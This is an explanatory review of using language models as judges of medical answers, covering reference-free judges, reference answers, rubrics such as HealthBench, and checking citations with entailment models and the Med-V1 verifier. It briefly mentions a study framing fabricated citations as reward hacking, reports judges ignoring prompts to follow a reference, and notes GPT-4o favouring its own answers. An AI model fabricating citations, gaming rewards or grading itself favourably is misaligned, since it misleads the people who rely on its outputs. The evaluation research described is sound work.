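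According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project summary from a centre at the National University of Singapore, majority voting reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output when at least four of the 14 judges flagged it reduced the error to 2.8%. A statistical correction based on human labels reduced it to 1.2%, but the labelling took about 200 hours. The best threshold for medical answers could well be different, because it depends on how lenient the judges are and how often they make the same mistakes.

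Allowing a judge to answer "not sure" should help on the questions it cannot answer, if it uses the option. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it will, although the judges in that paper had evidence to read. They could return a verdict that took neither side, but did so too rarely. In one condition, the judge had to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. In most of the cases studied, the judge had written down the counterevidence and then ruled against it in the same exchange. A reference-free judge has no conflicting texts in front of it to prompt doubt.

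### How many expert labels a judge can save

Many developers use a judge model to estimate how often a new model is right. The judge's individual errors matter less for this estimate if they cancel out. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that they may not, and that the ranking of models can even reverse.

A judge that uses its own answers as the key can rank a worse model above a better one. For example, suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 84 right. Models A and B both get those 84 right. Model A also gets five others right, for a true score of 89, and Model B gets ten others right, for a true score of 94. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same, so the judge also gives a model credit for each question they both get wrong. There are 11 such questions for Model A, which scores 95, and six for Model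 B, which scores 90.

Real rankings are rarely reversed so neatly, but a judge's errors can still distort them. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to rank the ten best models on that test in July 2024. The resulting order differed greatly from the true one. They also prove that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share *r* of answers, its estimate of a model's score can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − *r*. At 90% agreement, each model's estimated score can be off by up to ten points in either direction. The formula in the first section, under which a judge shrinks the gap between two models but keeps their order, holds only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both.

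Expert labels can remove this bias. The judge grades a large pool of answers and a small sample that experts also label. If the judge passes 80% of the pool, and the experts' pass rate on the sample is ten percentage points higher than the judge's, the corrected estimate is 90%. The remaining question is how many expert labels this saves compared with using experts alone.

With an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, the answer is

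labels needed = labels needed without the judge × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. This assumes that the corrected estimate and the plain average of the expert labels each get the best possible weight. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if it uses only the verdicts and ignores the content of the questions.

Their main result applies when the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades is right. In that case ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the labels.

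Suppose a hospital would need 1,000 expert labels to measure a new model's accuracy to within about two percentage points. If the model is right 90% of the time, about 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. The table applies the formula to four possible judges.

| What the judge flags in 1,000 answers | Agreement with experts | ρ² | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones | 90% | 0.44 | 556 |
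| 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones | 90% | 0.20 | 802 |
| Nothing | 90% | undefined | 1,000 |
| 90 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 98% | 0.79 | 210 |

The first three judges agree with the experts at the same rate, which equals the model's accuracy, but they save very different amounts of work. The first is the best that such a judge can be, yet half of its flags are false alarms. The limit exists because a judge no more accurate than the model makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find, and those mistakes obscure what it is meant to measure. If the model were right 99% of the time and the judge agreed with the experts equally often, the best case would require 505 labels. That number approaches 500 as errors become rarer but never falls below it.

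The limit doesn't apply to the fourth judge because it is much more accurate than the model it grades. A judge can be this much more accurate when a strong model grades a weak one, or when judging is easier than answering, as it may be with a good reference in the prompt. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

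The limit applies to measuring a model's average accuracy. A judge can still be useful for flagging individual answers for a doctor to review, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and each error caught is valuable.

### Medical questions and stronger judges

Krumdick and colleagues deliberately used questions with unambiguous answers, which many medical questions lack. They cite a health study in which Szymanski and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of professionals in dietetics and mental health. Agreement was only moderate, and the test had just 25 questions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested reference-free judges on safety rather than factual accuracy. The judges were unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and more reliable on overt harm such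 as violence. Harmful medical advice, like harmful financial advice, can look ordinary, so judges may well be unreliable on it too.

There is still a good case for using a strong judge without a reference. It can assess answers when no expert has written a reference and no search finds a suitable article. It also avoids the hour of expert work that Krumdick and colleagues needed for each question and reference answer. And its training covers far more sources than any one reference answer, which helps when the reference is incomplete or wrong.

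In one test, the researchers deliberately altered a reference answer so that it confused annuities, which pay a regular income, with individual retirement accounts, a type of American savings account. Although the prompt described the reference as always correct, GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and passed the response, which had the definitions right. Human annotators on the same project could note an error in a reference but were instructed to grade as if it were correct. GPT-4o overruled a wrong reference several times, and none of the other judges did.

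GPT-4o failed about 60 of the 200 questions, and current models would fail far fewer. If a judge's errors are concentrated on questions it could not have answered itself, a judge that can answer more questions should make fewer errors. But the models under test have improved too, and their remaining mistakes are likely to be on questions that are also hard for the judge.

Suppose, as an invented example, that judges catch 90% of wrong answers to questions they could answer themselves and 20% of the rest. An older model gives 300 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, and an older judge could have answered half of those 300 questions. The judge catches 165 errors, or 55%, and misses 135. A newer model gives 50 wrong answers, and a newer judge could have answered 20 of those questions. This judge catches 24 errors, or 48%, and misses 26. Far fewer undetected errors would reach users, even though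 the newer judge catches a smaller share of them.

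## Judging an answer against a reference answer or an expert rubric

A judge with a reference answer mainly has to compare two texts. Suppose the reference is "Chew 300 mg of aspirin unless you are allergic to it", and a chatbot's answer is "Chew 300 mg of acetylsalicylic acid, provided you can take it safely". The judge has to recognize that acetylsalicylic acid is aspirin and decide whether "provided you can take it safely" covers the allergy, but it doesn't need to know whether aspirin helps in a heart attack. It therefore needs some medical knowledge, but much less than the person who wrote the reference.

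Prompts differ in how strictly the judge must follow the reference. *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, uses a prompt that requires the judge to rely only on the expert's answer, not on its own medical knowledge. Other prompts allow credit for a correct answer that differs from the reference, but a judge without knowledge of the subject can't give that credit reliably.

### Rubrics

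An expert can write a rubric instead of a model answer. A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Each criterion has a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes something an answer should not do. The judge decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points.

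An invented rubric for the heart attack question shows how this works.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance at once | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Makes an exception for people allergic to aspirin | +7 | No | 0 |
| Advises chewing 300 mg of aspirin | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Tells the user to sit down and rest | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −9 | No | 0 |

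The answer earns 18 of 25 points, or 0.72. If it also suggested waiting, it would lose nine points and score 0.36. This scoring method resembles the weighted recall described earlier, with penalties added for harmful advice. The physician has already decided in the rubric how much the missing allergy warning matters, whereas a judge with a single reference answer and a choice of 0 or 1 would have to decide whether the omission makes the answer wrong.

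Criteria written for one question also seem to work better than broad ones such as "is accurate and complete". *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites an earlier study that found this on a general, non-medical test.

Even with a rubric, physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1, the judge in HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. Both rates were between 55% and 75%. A newer judge may not score much higher on this measure, because no verdict can match both physicians when they disagree.

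Some of the disagreement came from the way the conversations were written. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous as when it had no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller questions might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

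### What a correct solution fixes

A reference helps most when a wrong answer looks plausible. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to school and textbook physics questions. Three human markers had graded the same answers. The judges' average error ranged from 9% to 19% of the available marks without the official solution, and from 7% to 11% with it. The human markers differed from their own majority verdict by 5% on average.

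Yeadon and colleagues then looked at the most extreme disagreements, in which all five judges gave full marks and the humans gave zero, or the reverse. Giving the judges the solution reduced over-crediting from 13 cases to 2, but under-crediting rose from 9 cases to 12.

The question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool shows why over-crediting fell. GPT-3.5 counted the weight of the water, about 4.2 million newtons, but left out the pressure of the air above it. The correct total is 28 million newtons. Without the solution, all five judges accepted the answer because the method looked sound and the units were right. The mistake was easy to spot once they could see the official figure.

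Under-crediting instead occurs when a judge does not recognise that a second answer is also acceptable. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The official answer is 9.4 yards, and all five judges rejected 9.361. They also rejected reasonable estimates of how many books would fit in a library. Giving the judge a solution may make it even stricter, because the solution shows one acceptable answer without indicating how far others may differ.

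The rise from 9 to 12 is too small to prove this. The prompt that came with the solution also included an instruction to be strict, which could explain some of the extra rejections.

A medical experiment also found that marks were lower when the judge had a reference answer. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score ten models' answers from 0 to 5 on 63 questions about HIV. When they removed the expert's answer from the prompt, every model's score rose, by 0.73 points on average. This fits the pattern of over-crediting without a reference, but the clinicians in the study did not check how much of the extra strictness with the reference was deserved.

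Four clinicians rated nine answers that GPT-4o had scored with access to the expert's answer. GPT-4o ranked the answers much as the clinicians did, but it still scored safety too high, by 1.22 points on average. This may be because an expert's answer shows the right treatment but doesn't usually explain how much harm a different one would do.

### Right answers that do not match

In medicine, under-crediting can be a much larger problem than in the physics study. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) had five small models answer 100 French medical questions from MediQAl, each with a reference answer. A physician decided whether each of the 500 answers was medically equivalent to the reference, and accepted 150. The judges were given the same task. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

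| Judge | Right answers rejected, of 150 | Wrong answers accepted, of 350 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 102 | 15 | 77% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 35 | 76% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 66 | 46 | 78% | 0.71 |
| MedGemma 27B | 42 | 99 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 262 | 47% | 0.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, trained as a judge | 55 | 88 | 71% | 0.69 |

GPT-5.1 rejected two thirds of the answers that the physician accepted. Its accuracy was still 77%, but a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 70%. GPT-5.1 seems to have required a closer match than the physician did. That could be useful for screening out wrong answers, since it accepted only 15 of 350, but it would make any model under test look much worse than it is.

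In this table, "right" means that one physician judged the answer equivalent to the reference. A second clinician checked only ten answers and agreed on nine. A true answer that differs from the reference would count as wrong, so the study measures how well judges compare texts more than how well they recognise truth.

The judges' errors also depended on which model wrote the answer. GPT-5.1 and Gemini tended to reject correct answers from a fine-tuned Llama model, whose answers were shorter. Qwen3-Next agreed with the physician most closely on answers from other Qwen models. Such uneven strictness can distort a ranking of models even if all of them are judged against the same references.

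Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, at first accepted almost everything, but after training on 184 examples it improved to about the same accuracy as MedGemma. A clinician labelled most of the examples, and the rest were derived from those or from the reference answers.

### Several references, or facts from elsewhere

Giving the judge several experts' answers is one way to reduce under-crediting. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected patients' questions about wounds and skin conditions, along with photographs and several doctors' answers. They varied the number of reference answers in the prompt and measured how well the judges' scores correlated with doctors' ratings.

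| Reference answers | Wounds, GPT-4o | Wounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Skin, GPT-4o | Skin, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The first reference helped in every column. More references helped with wounds but not consistently with skin conditions, possibly because the doctors' answers about skin varied so much. Both judging methods are old, and even their best correlations are modest.

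Yim and colleagues also scored one doctor's answer about a wound as if a model had written it, using two other doctors' answers as references. On the English questions, GPT-4o gave these answers an average of 0.55 out of 1, although doctors found 97.5% of one another's answers acceptable. GPT-4o gave its own answers 0.61, while the human experts gave them 0.86. GPT-4o therefore ranked its own answers above the doctors' answers, the reverse of the experts' ranking.

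The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o's answers had three references to match instead of two, and GPT-4o graded its own answers. But self-preference cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's answers also scored higher on the word-matching measures BLEU and ROUGE.

Another way is to look up the facts when an answer doesn't match the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied general-knowledge questions, each with a list of accepted answers. In 624 cases, a judge that saw only the list wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the list was incomplete. A match was therefore strong evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

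Their grader, FactForm, uses this difference. It accepts an answer that matches the list unless the answer also contains a serious error. If there is no match, it checks the answer against a short note of facts from Wikipedia, which a model prepares from the question alone so that the answer cannot influence the search. If the note doesn't settle the matter, FactForm relies on the judge's own knowledge and gives partial credit when the judge is unsure.

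On new questions, right answers lost an average of 0.08 points out of 1 under FactForm, compared with 0.20 under a judge that saw only the list and gave yes-or-no verdicts. Wrong answers gained 0.07 points under FactForm and 0.03 under the other judge. This is an improvement overall, but a hospital might not accept giving wrong answers more than twice as much credit in order to reject fewer right ones. Wikipedia is also much more likely to settle a trivia question than a question about treatment.

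### When the judge disagrees with the reference

All of this assumes that the judge follows the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. They used 13 judge models and about 3,450 questions from four non-medical data sets. For each question, they wrote one answer that agreed with the correct reference and one that agreed with the wrong reference. A judge that follows the reference should accept whichever answer agrees with the reference in its prompt, even if that reference is wrong.

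In a random swap, the false reference came from another question with the same type of answer. For example, the reference answer for the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126. The table shows the results of random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Accuracy with true reference | Accuracy with false reference | Accepted answers that matched the false reference | Rejected answers that contradicted it |
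|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points, mostly because it rejected answers that agreed with the false reference. The small reasoning version of Qwen3 made the opposite error, accepting most answers that agreed with the truth as well as most that agreed with the reference. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference, and its accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points on any of the four data sets.

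The judges' own beliefs seem to explain most of the failures. When the false reference was an answer the judge itself had given, accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell most for facts that never change and least for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs.

Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference helped only partly, reducing the fall on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the fall to 66.2 points, because it used the reasoning to argue that the reference was wrong.

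The physics judges behaved more like GPT-5. Yeadon and colleagues also gave them false solutions, made by changes such as moving a decimal point or reversing a sign. On the 652 answers that the human markers had given full marks, the judges' average error was between 29% and 60% of the marks with a false solution, compared with 12% or less with no solution. GPT-5.2 was among the judges most affected overall.

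So newer models seem more likely to follow a wrong reference than GPT-4o, which also overruled a few wrong references in the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues. But Lee and colleagues count a verdict that follows a false reference as correct, while Yeadon and colleagues count it as an error.

In medicine, whether a judge should follow the reference or its own knowledge depends on which is more up to date. Doctors once advised many healthy older people to take a daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. Large trials in 2018 found little benefit and more bleeding, and US guidance now recommends against starting it at 60 or over. Suppose a chatbot gives the new advice. If the expert's reference is also new but the judge learned the old advice, a judge that follows the reference will accept the answer, while one that relies on its own knowledge may reject it. If the reference is old and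 the judge has learned the new advice, following the reference will make it reject a correct answer that it might otherwise accept.

The 48.7-point fall probably overstates the danger from a new medical finding, which is rarely as implausible as the claim that a university has 126 campuses. When Lee and colleagues tried plausible swaps, such as the claim that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by 22 points and GPT-5's by 1.3. But long-standing medical advice resembles the stable facts on which the judges were most likely to rely on their own knowledge over the reference, so a developer who uses an older or smaller judge can expect some grading errors when such advice changes.

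A developer can test for this by swapping a sample of references and counting how often the verdicts change to match the new reference. It would also help to ask the judge separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference itself looks wrong. An expert could then review cases where the two verdicts conflict.

### Writing references and keeping them current

An expert has to write every reference. This is practical for a fixed test such as the 63 HIV questions, because developers can reuse the references for every new model. The method doesn't work for a chatbot in daily use, because patients ask new questions that have no reference.

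Reference answers can also become outdated. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a judge gave a correct answer zero because the list of accepted answers was out of date. They estimate that the labels in their data set were wrong for about 30% of the answers marked incorrect, but only about 4% of those marked correct. Outdated entries are only one cause of these errors, but they will keep accumulating in medical references unless someone reviews the references when guidelines change.

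The hardest questions for this method are those with several good answers. Yeadon and colleagues also had the five models mark 55 sets of short physics essays. Guidance on what an essay might include did not help the models rank the sets as the human markers did. Marked examples brought the models' average mark close to the human average, but their rankings still matched the human rankings no better than chance. The human markers hardly agreed with each other either; their average correlation was 0.05.

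Many medical questions are less clear-cut than a physics calculation but less open-ended than an essay. A question about a drug's dose may have one right answer, while two doctors can reasonably suggest different first steps for a slow-healing wound. A rubric could give credit for either step, but only if the person who wrote it had thought of both.

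## Judging a claim against the article it cites

A patient's new question has no reference answer, but a chatbot's reply often cites articles for its claims. A judge or verifier can compare those claims with the cited articles. This checks attribution, meaning whether an article supports the claim, but doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

### From the citation to a verdict

Software finds the cited article, fetches its text and pairs it with the claim. A model then returns support, contradict or not enough information.

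Finding the cited article requires a proper lookup, because models are bad at recognising real references. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models had to tell 50 valid references from 50 invalid ones. They averaged 38% accuracy even though they could search online, while guessing would have given 50%. The best model reached 56%, marking all the invalid references and 44 of the valid ones as invalid.

*CiteCheck* (2026) describes a system that relies less on the model. Software retrieves the closest matching publication, and the model only scores how well its details match the citation, from 0 to 10. A middling score means a recognisable paper with some details wrong, and a low score means an unrelated or invented paper.

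To check references in medical answers, Jin and colleagues used PubMed's citation matcher, kept the top match, and counted references without a match as fabricated. But a failed lookup may only mean that the database doesn't include the work. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly for this reason. A judge with web search then reviewed the 31,980 citations that the lookup didn't confirm.

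The checker also needs a rule for careless references. The same study treats a wrong year as an error in a real citation, but a real title with another work's authors as a fabrication. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, has 14 types of error, four of which involve works that exist. Leaving out those four types changes the rank of 12 of the 20 tools tested. Counting a tool's flags on them as false accusations changes the rank of 16 tools and puts a different tool first.

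A wrong year in a reference does a patient little harm if the reference still leads to the right article. A wrong PubMed number can be worse because it may lead to a real but unrelated article. In one case, GPT-5 gave a number for a claim about skin moisturisers that belonged to an article on keyhole-surgery imaging.

The software then fetches the article's text, often just the title and abstract, so a claim that depends on a detail in the full article may be labeled "not enough information". If a sentence cites two articles, Jin and colleagues' prompt repeats the claim for each one. This keeps each comparison simple, but a claim that needs both articles for support may fail when checked against each one separately.

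### Three kinds of checker

A frontier model (one of the most capable general models) needs a prompt that restricts it to the cited text. The prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, gives the judge the question, the claim and a passage quoted from a guideline. The judge may use only the passage as evidence, but it can use the question to tell which patients the claim is about if the claim doesn't say. If the passage contradicts any point in the claim, the verdict is "contradicted". A judge that cannot choose between two verdicts must pick the one that gives less credit.

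Detailed rules like these can make a large difference. In *Cherry-pick Override*, four judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, checked general claims and could answer "conflicting" when the evidence was mixed. When the prompt only named the possible verdicts, they took a side on 59% to 64% of the claims that annotators had labelled conflicting. A prompt with definitions and three worked examples reduced this to between 21% and 48%.

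An entailment model is much smaller and doesn't write text. It reads a passage and a claim and returns three probabilities: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither. Developers usually train these models on pairs of sentences, so a checker may have to feed in an abstract one sentence at a time and combine the results.

Small trained verifiers, such as Med-V1 and AttrScore-3B, are language models trained on claims paired with sources. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AttrScore-3B with four other checkers on 208 labelled pairs from SciFact.

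| Checker | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small trained verifier | 10% | 46% |
| The judge from OpenScholar, a literature-search system | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for scoring answers | 70% | 4% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 75% | 3% |

Much of the difference between the checkers comes from where each one sets the cut-off between support and no support. Goo and colleagues also calculated how often each checker gives a supported claim a higher score than an unsupported one. The result was 0.88 for AttrScore, 0.90 for DeBERTa and 0.87 for GPT-4o, with overlapping margins of error. With a more lenient cut-off, DeBERTa would behave much like the other two. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current frontier model might do better than all three.

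The reported share of unsupported citations can therefore depend largely on the choice of checker. On the same set of cited answers, it ranged from about 3% to about 18%, mostly because the strict checkers rejected good citations. The checkers also often flagged different citations. If two had flagged 100 each, only about 27 to 30 would have been the same.

Two checkers can find support for nearly the same share of claims and still disagree about which claims are supported. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two checkers found support for 51% and 52% of 9,226 claims but gave different verdicts on a quarter of the claims.

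Goo and colleagues suggest setting the cut-off with human labels. They take *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported, sort them by the checker's score from lowest to highest, and use the score in position *k* as the cut-off:

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up,

where *α* is the share of unsupported citations that the user is willing to miss. With 99 labelled citations and an *α* of 0.1, *k* is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 possible places among the 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the cut-off. This holds only if new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. It also places no limit on false alarms, so a weak checker would meet the target by flagging many good citations.

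### Where the entailment model went wrong

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, November 2026) compared a DeBERTa entailment model with three small open-weight language models. It used 448 claims from SciFact and 1,587 from CliniFact, a set of claims about clinical research. For each claim, software picked the five most relevant sentences from the source. DeBERTa read them one at a time, while the language models read all five together. The last three columns show, for each label, the share of claims the checker got right.

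| Checker | Macro-F1 | Support | Contradict | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.32 | 68% | 89% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 82% | 27% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 74% | 39% | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 63% | 80% | 96% |

In Goo and colleagues' test, DeBERTa rarely accepted a claim without good evidence. Here it took a side on almost every claim that had none. The rule for combining the five sentences explains much of this. It adds up the support probabilities and the contradiction probabilities, weighting each sentence by its relevance, and then calculates

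support share = total support ÷ (total support + total contradiction).

The verdict is "support" if support's share of the non-neutral probability is at least 0.52, "contradict" if it is 0.48 or less, and "not enough information" if it falls between the two. The rule ignores the neutral probability so that four irrelevant sentences cannot outweigh one relevant sentence. But when all five sentences are irrelevant, the verdict depends on two very small probabilities. For one claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral and the remaining 3% split 55 to 45 in favour of support, so the verdict was "support".

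Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues had chosen this rule and its cut-off using 166 other claims, none of them labelled "not enough information", so they could not have found the problem during tuning. On the SciFact claims alone, DeBERTa's accuracy was 74%, within the language models' range of 70% to 78%, so its low overall score is weak evidence against entailment models in general. All the "contradict" claims came from SciFact and all the "not enough information" claims came from CliniFact, so it is hard to separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the data set.

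A cautious combination of DeBERTa and the language model returned "support" or "contradict" only if both models agreed, and "not enough information" otherwise. With Qwen3 as the language model, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones. The two models agreed on only 31% of claims, but they were right on 91% of those. Agreement could help identify verdicts that need no further review, but disagreement is a poor reason to return "not enough information".

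### Training Med-V1

Jin and colleagues, mostly from the US National Library of Medicine, wanted their verifier, Med-V1, to match frontier models at a much lower cost. They trained two versions with three billion parameters each, one based on Llama 3.2 and the other on Qwen2.5.

Expert labels are expensive, so other models created the training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims for each of a million PubMed articles, one that the article should support and one that it should refute. The prompt for refuted claims discouraged words such as "not", which might give the answer away. A search tool then found the ten most relevant articles for each claim, which gave about 20 million claim-article pairs. This process paired the aprotinin claim in the first section with a study that contradicts it.

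GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs from −2 to +2. Jin and colleagues kept the claims whose articles had received mixed scores, and had Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini score those pairs too. They added a pair to the training set only if at least two models gave the same score and the third was within one point of it. For example, scores of +1, +1 and 0 gave a label of +1, but scores of +2, +2 and 0 excluded the pair. About 1.5 million pairs remained, with 38% labelled as agreement, 36% as neutral and 25% as contradiction. The filter probably removed many wrong labels, but also many of the hardest cases.

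In the first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, Med-V1 learned to reproduce the explanation and the score for each pair. The second stage was reinforcement learning. Med-V1 wrote five answers for each pair, and each answer earned

reward = 0.5 × (2 − |predicted score − label|).

An exact match received a reward of 1, a score one point off received 0.5, and a score at the opposite extreme or an answer in the wrong format received −1. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely.

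If the label was +2 and the five answers were +2, +2, +1, +1 and 0, their rewards would be 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, averaging 0.6. Training would encourage the two exact answers, slightly discourage the two that were off by one, and strongly discourage the 0.

The second stage raised average accuracy on the tests below only slightly, from 0.720 to 0.728 for the Llama version and from 0.729 to 0.732 for the Qwen version, which got worse on three of the five data sets. One possible reason is that the reward treats all one-point errors alike, even though confusing 0 with +1 turns "not enough information" into "support" while confusing +2 with +1 leaves the three-way verdict unchanged.

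### Why the best models score alike

Jin and colleagues tested Med-V1 on 14,274 pairs from five data sets.

| Data set | Pairs | Where the claims come from |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 340 | Sentences in papers that cite other papers |
| HealthVer | 903 | Health claims made by the public and in the media |
| MedAESQA | 9,106 | Health answers written by language models, with their citations |
| PubMedQA-Fact | 500 | Article titles phrased as questions, set against the abstract without its conclusion |
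| BioASQ-Fact | 3,425 | Yes-or-no questions written by biomedical experts |

The frontier models, which ranged from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5, had average accuracies between 0.717 and 0.736. The two versions of Med-V1 scored 0.728 and 0.732, while the models they were built from scored 0.511 and 0.515. The average weights each data set equally, so one SciFact pair counts as much as 27 MedAESQA pairs. On MedAESQA, the closest of the five data sets to checking a chatbot's citations, the Llama version of Med-V1 scored 0.748, the Qwen version 0.733 and GPT-5 0.703.

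GPT-5 can presumably read an abstract better than models a tiny fraction of its size. To find out what was limiting the scores, two annotators reviewed 100 of each version's supposed errors, 20 from each data set.

| What the annotators found | Llama version | Qwen version |
|---|---|---|
| Med-V1's verdict was also acceptable | 62 | 65 |
| The claim was unclear or badly formed | 6 | 6 |
| Med-V1 misread the source or lacked knowledge | 10 | 9 |
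| Med-V1 understood the source but drew the wrong conclusion | 22 | 20 |

One claim, that software exists to analyse a certain kind of microscope image automatically, was labelled "support", but the article was only about creating such images. Med-V1 also made mistakes. Its verdict was "support" for the claim that seizures caused by fever make epilepsy more likely to develop, even though, according to its explanation, the source did not directly confirm this.

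If the same proportions held for every error, the true accuracy of both versions would be about 0.90. This estimate is rough because the annotators could see Med-V1's explanations, which may have swayed them, and they did not look for cases where Med-V1 had matched a wrong label.

Wrong labels also narrow the gap between good checkers' scores. In a hypothetical test with two possible verdicts and 20% of the labels wrong, a checker that is right 95% of the time would score 0.77, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 0.74. The better checker is marked wrong each time it correctly disagrees with a bad label. So the frontier models may differ in accuracy by more than their scores do, and Jin and colleagues don't conclude that the task is solved. Med-V1's position in the group is less surprising, because it learned from labels that very similar models had agreed on.

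### How far people agree on support

Good labels are hard to produce because people disagree about what counts as support. Annotators scored 100 of the training pairs separately, then agreed on a label for each. Their separate scores matched the agreed labels even less often on the five-point scale than in the three-verdict results given in the first section.

| Who or what gave the label | Same score as the agreed label | Same verdict after merging to three |
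|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 54 | 73 |
| Annotator 2 | 57 | 75 |
| Annotator 3 | 69 | 78 |
| Models' combined label | 74 | 87 |

The models' combined label matched the agreed label better than any of the three people did, even though each person had helped decide the agreed label. But the 100 pairs had all survived the filter, so the models largely agreed on them, which gave the models an advantage over the annotators. The vote may not have helped much either, since Llama 3.3 70B alone matched the agreed score 73 times.

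More than a third of the annotators' mismatches were only about strength, such as +1 instead of +2, and the rest changed the verdict. A checker that agrees with expert labels about three quarters of the time may therefore do about as well as one expert compared with a group, and a higher score on the same labels might not mean better judgement.

### Partial support

One MedAESQA claim lists four treatments as effective for the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The cited article covers two of them and doesn't mention the others. The data set labels this pair of claim and article neutral, but Med-V1 scored it +1. Jin and colleagues converted that score to "support" when they merged the scores, so it counted as an error.

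"Support" would reassure readers about two treatments that the article never discusses, while "not enough information" would hide the evidence for the other two. Splitting the claim into four avoids both problems by giving each treatment its own verdict.

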